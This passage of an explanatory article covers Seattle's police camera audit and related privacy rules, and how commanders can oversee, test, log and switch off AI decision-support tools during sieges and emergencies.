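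The day after the audit came out, Wilson announced that the city would expand its cameras and carry out most of the recommendations within six months. Her plan includes a public dashboard, clearer rules on access and logs, and regular internal audits, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle moving forward with CCTV camera installation, mayor says*. PubliCola reported that the plan did not include the warrant requirement.

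Bob Kettle, who chairs the council's public safety committee, said the council would take up the recommendations. He also said he had known about the draft policies as early as mid-2024, before the centre opened. The Community Not Cameras Coalition argued that none of the recommendations would prevent federal agencies from obtaining footage.

There were also questions about the auditors' independence. Shon Barnes, the police chief at the time, had sat on the Policing Project's advisory board and resigned from the board after the city decided on the audit. Barnett reported that Axon had paid for some of the Policing Project's earlier work. The project left Axon's ethics board, however, after the company announced plans for drones armed with Tasers. There is little sign that these connections softened the audit, which criticised both the police and informal arrangements with Axon.

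Some American privacy rules can directly affect a live operation. In March 2026 Seattle's police switched off about 400 number-plate readers in patrol cars because the technology did not yet meet a new state law. Wilson has also promised to shut down the cameras for at least 60 days if the city receives a law enforcement request for footage that it cannot legally refuse. If a siege happened during that shutdown, the command centre would not have its usual camera images.

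California goes further in requiring police to keep the software's output, but only for written reports. Since January 2026, police there must say when AI helped to write an official report, and must keep the first draft for as long as they keep the report. That law sets no similar duty for recommendations on a commander's screen. None of these American rules sets an error rate that a dispatch program must meet.

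### Ten seconds, ten minutes, ten hours

All these rules require human judgement, but few specify how long it should take. A commander with ten seconds to decide can use only two of the abilities in Article 14, disregarding the output or stopping the tool. An adult reads about four words a second, so reading 40 words on a screen would take all ten seconds.

The rest of the oversight has to happen beforehand, when somebody decides what the alarm can detect, what the screen will show beside it, and what happens if the commander does nothing. In the invented siege above the bakery, those decisions were up to the people who designed the display.

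Ten minutes is enough to check one or two facts. The commander could ask the negotiators whether they also heard a threat, or have an analyst open the report behind a danger score. She will not have time to work out which question matters most, so the tool's instructions should name the inputs that are most often wrong. A second person can also check a face match in that time. Article 14 normally requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it, though governments can exempt police where they consider this disproportionate.

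A commander who has ten hours can get almost everything the rules provide for. A tactical adviser can examine the recommendation, an analyst can rebuild it from the original reports, and a judge can rule on a search. The difficulty is keeping trained oversight in place for that long. The officer trained to oversee the tool who is on duty at noon may be off duty by midnight, so each shift needs one, and the handover should cover the errors the tool has already made that day.

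### What to settle before the siege

Police should test a tool on their own data before relying on it. Police1's *AI is coming to real-time policing. What should chiefs be asking?* advises chiefs to measure performance without the tool, run a limited pilot, and decide in advance which errors would be unacceptable. The advice is sound, though its author offers to help departments with this work.

Small tests prove less than they seem to. Suppose a tool gives no dangerous recommendation in 30 exercises. If its true rate of dangerous recommendations were 9.5%, it would still have about a 5% chance of passing:

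(1 − 0.095)³⁰ ≈ 0.05

Police would need 299 exercises without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a tool's failure rate is no higher than 1%. They could test a transcription program on 299 radio messages in a few days, but no force will run 299 siege exercises. Testing therefore can't justify as much trust in a tool that recommends when to enter a building as in one that transcribes call signs.

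Evaluations also have to use the right measure of success. The Seattle Police Department's *New Analysis* (2026) examined 220,000 responses to 911 calls and reported that officers were three times more likely to make an arrest when the centre's analysts helped. But it counted any action by an analyst as help, even checking a camera that showed nothing useful. Analysts may also have focused on cases where an arrest was already likely. The University of Pennsylvania should report the results of a separate evaluation in late 2027.

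Tests go out of date when the software changes. Police1's *AI*, a guide for commanders, warns that new AI features often arrive in routine updates that senior leaders haven't discussed. The contract could require the supplier to announce every change and leave new features off until the police have tested them. Seattle's informal understanding with Axon covers part of this, but Axon could drop it.

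A fallback should work without the tool and, as far as possible, without the network the tool uses. It might consist of printed maps, a radio channel for assigning units, and a whiteboard for the captor's demands. Staff should practise switching to it in the middle of an exercise, with a full queue of calls. An untested switch may fail, as the London Ambulance Service found in 1992.

The force also needs to store what the tool received, what it displayed, which version and settings it was using, and what the officer did next. An officer should be responsible for placing a hold on all siege records on the first day. Under a five-day deletion rule like Seattle's, footage recorded on Monday would be gone by Saturday unless someone saved it. The hold should last until every inquest, trial and claim has ended, but the force can still delete ordinary footage of passers-by on schedule.

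The first Police1 article notes that a supplier can host the data, back it up and control access to it even if the contract says the police own it. So the contract should also let a coroner or other investigator read the logs without the supplier's permission, question its engineers, and rerun the same version of the program. It should let the police take the records with them when they change suppliers.

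Last, somebody on every shift must have the authority to switch the tool off. A siege commander should be able to remove its recommendations from her own operation at once and explain why later. A named senior officer who can be reached at night should decide whether to withdraw it across the city, since dispatchers may be using the same program for emergencies elsewhere, such as a heart attack. Either officer should be able to turn off the advice while the program keeps recording, because investigators will want the log most if the tool has gone wrong.
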